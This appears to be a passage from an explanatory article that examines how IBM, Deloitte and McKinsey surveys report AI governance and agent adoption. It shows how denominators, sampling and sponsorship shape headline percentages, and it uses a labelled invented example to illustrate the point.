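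An unclear denominator can make it impossible to tell whether a figure rose or fell. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations required approval before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier. But the 45% was a share of the organisations with a policy, and neither Security Management nor ComplexDiscovery makes clear whether the 38% is too. If it is, the share of all organisations requiring approval fell from about 17% to about 12%, but if the 38% covers all 602 organisations, that share more than doubled.

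One result in the 2026 edition relates more directly to the controls an agent needs. Only 46% of organisations reported securing non-human identities (the credentials of machines and agents) in their AI workflows. According to Baker Donelson, 36% of those organisations, or about 17% of the whole sample, monitored how the identities behaved. The 54% that did not report securing these credentials could include companies with excellent policies.

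### Surveys that ask about agents

For its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders at director level or above in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 21% reported that their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Many of the 79% without a mature governance model made little or no use of agents. Of the same respondents, 77% reported that their organisation used agents minimally or not at all, and a company with no agents doesn't need a mature way to govern them. The share of agent users that lacked mature governance would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from these two percentages. Since 23% used agents at least moderately and 21% had a mature model, anywhere from none to about 91% of those users (21 ÷ 23) could have had one.

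"Not mature" can also describe both a company with no controls and one that has approval gates, narrow credentials and logs but still thinks it has work to do. Deloitte prints the survey question beneath most of its charts, but reports the 21% figure without the question or a definition of "mature".

McKinsey, another consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and measured how widely companies use agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). It defined agents as systems based on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% in 2025. Among those from smaller organisations, the share was 22%, almost unchanged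 from 2025. The share whose organisations did not use agents at all was 27% for large organisations and 41% for smaller ones.

Adoption figures depend on wording as much as governance figures do. The 40% refers to large organisations scaling agents in at least one function. Only about two in ten of all respondents reported scaling them across the whole organisation, and no more than 12% reported doing so in any particular function. Large companies also have a lot of weight in the overall figures. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026), 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, although such companies are a tiny share of all businesses.

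Comparing these surveys with each other is also risky. McKinsey's 40% and Deloitte's 21% come from different respondents, surveyed about nine months apart, and the 40% covers only large organisations. The two figures therefore don't show that half the companies scaling agents lack mature governance.

The table lists the main results. IBM's figures for 2026 come from its own publications and ComplexDiscovery's account of the report.

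| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Share of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, breaches from March 2024 to February 2025 | People at 600 breached organisations | Policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI | All 600 | 63% had none in place: 41% had no policy, 22% were developing one |
| Same | Same | Proper AI access controls | The 13% with an AI-related breach, about 78 | 97% lacked them |
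| IBM, breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | People at 602 breached organisations | Policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI | All 602 | 68% had none in place: 35% had no policy, 33% were developing one |
| Same | Same | Proper AI access controls | The 21% with an AI-related breach, about 126 | 92% lacked them |
| Deloitte, August to September 2025 | 3,235 senior leaders | A mature model for governing autonomous agents | Companies surveyed | 21% had one |
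| Same | Same | "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" | All 3,235 | 23% at least moderately |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Extent of agent use | 595 people at large organisations; 1,035 at smaller ones | 40% and 22% scaling agents |

### One population, three headlines

An invented example shows how much a survey result can depend on the question and the denominator. Suppose that of 1,000 organisations, 400 have a finished AI policy, 400 are writing one and 200 have done neither. Half of the 1,000 lack proper access controls for their AI. During the year, 100 of them have an AI-related security incident, and 97 of those 100 lack proper controls.

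| Question | Organisations counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have no AI policy, not even a draft? | All 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Do you lack a finished AI policy? | All 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Did you lack proper AI access controls? | The 100 with an incident | 97 | 97% |
| Did you lack proper AI access controls? | All 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

Every row is true, but a vendor could advertise the 97%, and a trade association that wanted to avoid regulation could cite the 20%. A newspaper that wrote that 97% of organisations lack AI access controls would be reporting nearly double the true share.

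The 97% also doesn't show whether access controls prevent incidents. In this example they seem to help a great deal, because 19.4% of the organisations without controls had an incident (97 of 500), compared with 0.6% of those with controls (3 of 500). But if 970 of the 1,000 organisations had lacked controls, the incident rate would have been 10% both without controls (97 of 970) and with them (3 of 30). The figure would still be 97%, although controls would have made no difference. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how many organisations without an incident also lacked controls.

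### Who answers, and what they know

The people who answer a survey may not know what their organisation is running. In the 2025 edition of the IBM study, 8% of organisations were unsure whether their breach involved an AI security incident, and 11% were unsure whether they had experienced one involving shadow AI. One executive Deloitte interviewed discovered that the company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models. Without an inventory, a respondent can accurately report that a policy exists but can only guess whether it covers every agent.

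A respondent's job also affects the answer. Deloitte surveyed only senior leaders, half from IT and half from other parts of the business. An executive who approved a policy may consider the company's agents governed, while the engineer who connects them knows they all share one access token with broad permissions. None of the results above compares what executives and engineers at the same company report about governance. Answers did differ by seniority on another subject in McKinsey's survey, where Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of midlevel managers and individual contributors reported at least one strain from using AI, such as mental fatigue, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

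McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations and includes the governance of agents. Its respondents were directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They should know more about their company's controls than the average executive, but some of them are assessing their own work. Companies where nobody has such a role would also be unlikely to take part, so the survey probably undercounts organisations without AI governance.

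The choice of which organisations to survey can bias the results in either direction. The web page for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* describes the surveyed companies as on the leading edge of AI, so they may have more experience of governing agents than most. IBM studies only breached organisations, which may have worse controls than others. But IBM believes its sample favours organisations with mature privacy or security programmes, and it did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. ComplexDiscovery thinks the 68% is more likely to understate the problem than overstate it, but concludes that the study can't establish the direction or size of any bias.

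Official statistics could provide a check, because a statistical office can draw a random sample from a register of all businesses, including small ones that use no AI. It could first ask whether a business uses agents, then ask only those that do about governance. That would also give the figure missing from Deloitte's results.

### Sponsors that sell the remedy

IBM sells software for managing identities and securing data, and its article about the 2026 results, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), ends by promoting some of that software. Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice on adopting AI. All three stand to gain if readers conclude that their own organisations are behind.

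A sponsor influences which questions the survey asks and which answers become headlines. This doesn't make the answers false, and IBM's report describes its limitations in more detail than most commercial surveys do. In May 2026, Ponemon surveyed the same organisations again about advanced AI models with strong cyber capabilities. IBM reports that 85% of breached organisations planned to spend more on security tools and governance in response to such models. In the original research, 64% had planned to spend more after their breach.

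The share of organisations planning to spend more rose from 64% to 85%, but this may be mostly because the second figure counts fewer organisations. Of the original 602, 456 answered the second survey, and only 356 of those were aware of the new models. ComplexDiscovery points out that the 85% is a share of those 356, whereas the 64% is a share of the original sample. If the 100 unaware organisations had no plans to spend more, about 303 of the 456 did, or 66%, which is barely higher than the original 64%.

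### Whether a policy reduces incidents

IBM claimed in 2025 that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached". Its study included only organisations that had been breached, so it can't show what makes a breach more likely. It could still compare how often organisations with and without an AI governance policy had a breach involving AI, but the 2025 report does not publish that comparison.

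In IBM's report, breaches at organisations with AI governance policies cost about $147,000 less than the $4.44 million average, a difference of roughly 3%. IBM examined 30 such factors, each in isolation. Employee training was associated with a saving of about $192,000, and appointing a chief information security officer with one of about $114,000. An organisation with an AI policy probably also trains its staff and employs a security chief, so the figures can't show which of these reduced the cost. They also measure the cost of all kinds of breach, not the chance that an agent will cause one.

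The 2026 figures allow a rough comparison of AI-related breach rates in organisations with and without access controls. ComplexDiscovery reports that 40% of all 602 organisations, or about 241, applied access controls to their AI models and data. About 10 of the 126 organisations with an AI-related breach had proper access controls. If both figures measure the same thing, about 4% of organisations with controls (10 of 241) reported an AI-related breach, compared with about 32% of those without (116 of 361).

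The difference is large enough to take seriously, but some of it may come from how the questions were worded. The 92% figure concerns "proper" controls, and people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to decide that its controls weren't proper. People at other organisations had less reason to doubt their controls, and may have counted some that would also have failed. The calculation also covers only organisations that had already been breached in some way.

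These figures do not support a similar calculation for policies. Between the two editions, the share of organisations with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%, while the share with an AI-related breach rose from 13% to 21%. Missing policies could have contributed to the rise in breaches, but so could wider use of AI, more interest from attackers or the change of sample.

Even a direct comparison of incidents at organisations with and without an AI policy could mislead. Some organisations write a policy because they have had an incident, which would make policies look harmful. Large companies are also more likely to have both a policy and many agents, so a fair comparison would count incidents per agent rather than per company.

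A better study would first record each organisation's policies, agents and enforced controls, then count its incidents over the following year. This seems feasible, since 76% of the original organisations answered Ponemon's second survey. Until someone does such a study, the case for a policy rests mainly on reasoning. A policy can give someone the job of checking an agent's credentials and the authority to refuse a deployment. But if nobody does those checks, the policy has the same weakness as a written rule that an agent can ignore.

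### What a reader can fairly claim

These surveys support the claim that many organisations lack AI governance, because that claim doesn't require a random sample. About 211 of the 602 organisations in IBM's 2026 study had no AI policy, and about 199 more had not finished one. If IBM is right that its sample favours mature programmes, these organisations had at least some interest in security.

Surveys do not establish what percentage of organisations in general lack AI governance. The best-known figure comes from a non-random sample of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 68% had no finished AI governance policy, though about half of that group were developing one. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing AI agents, but most of the companies surveyed hardly used agents.

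None of these figures gives the share of deployed agents that nobody tested or approved, which would be the most useful figure for readers worried about unsafe deployment. Researchers could measure it by asking each organisation to list its agents and state who approved each one, what tests it passed and what its credentials allow it to do. An organisation that couldn't complete the list would also learn more about its own governance than it could from an industry average.
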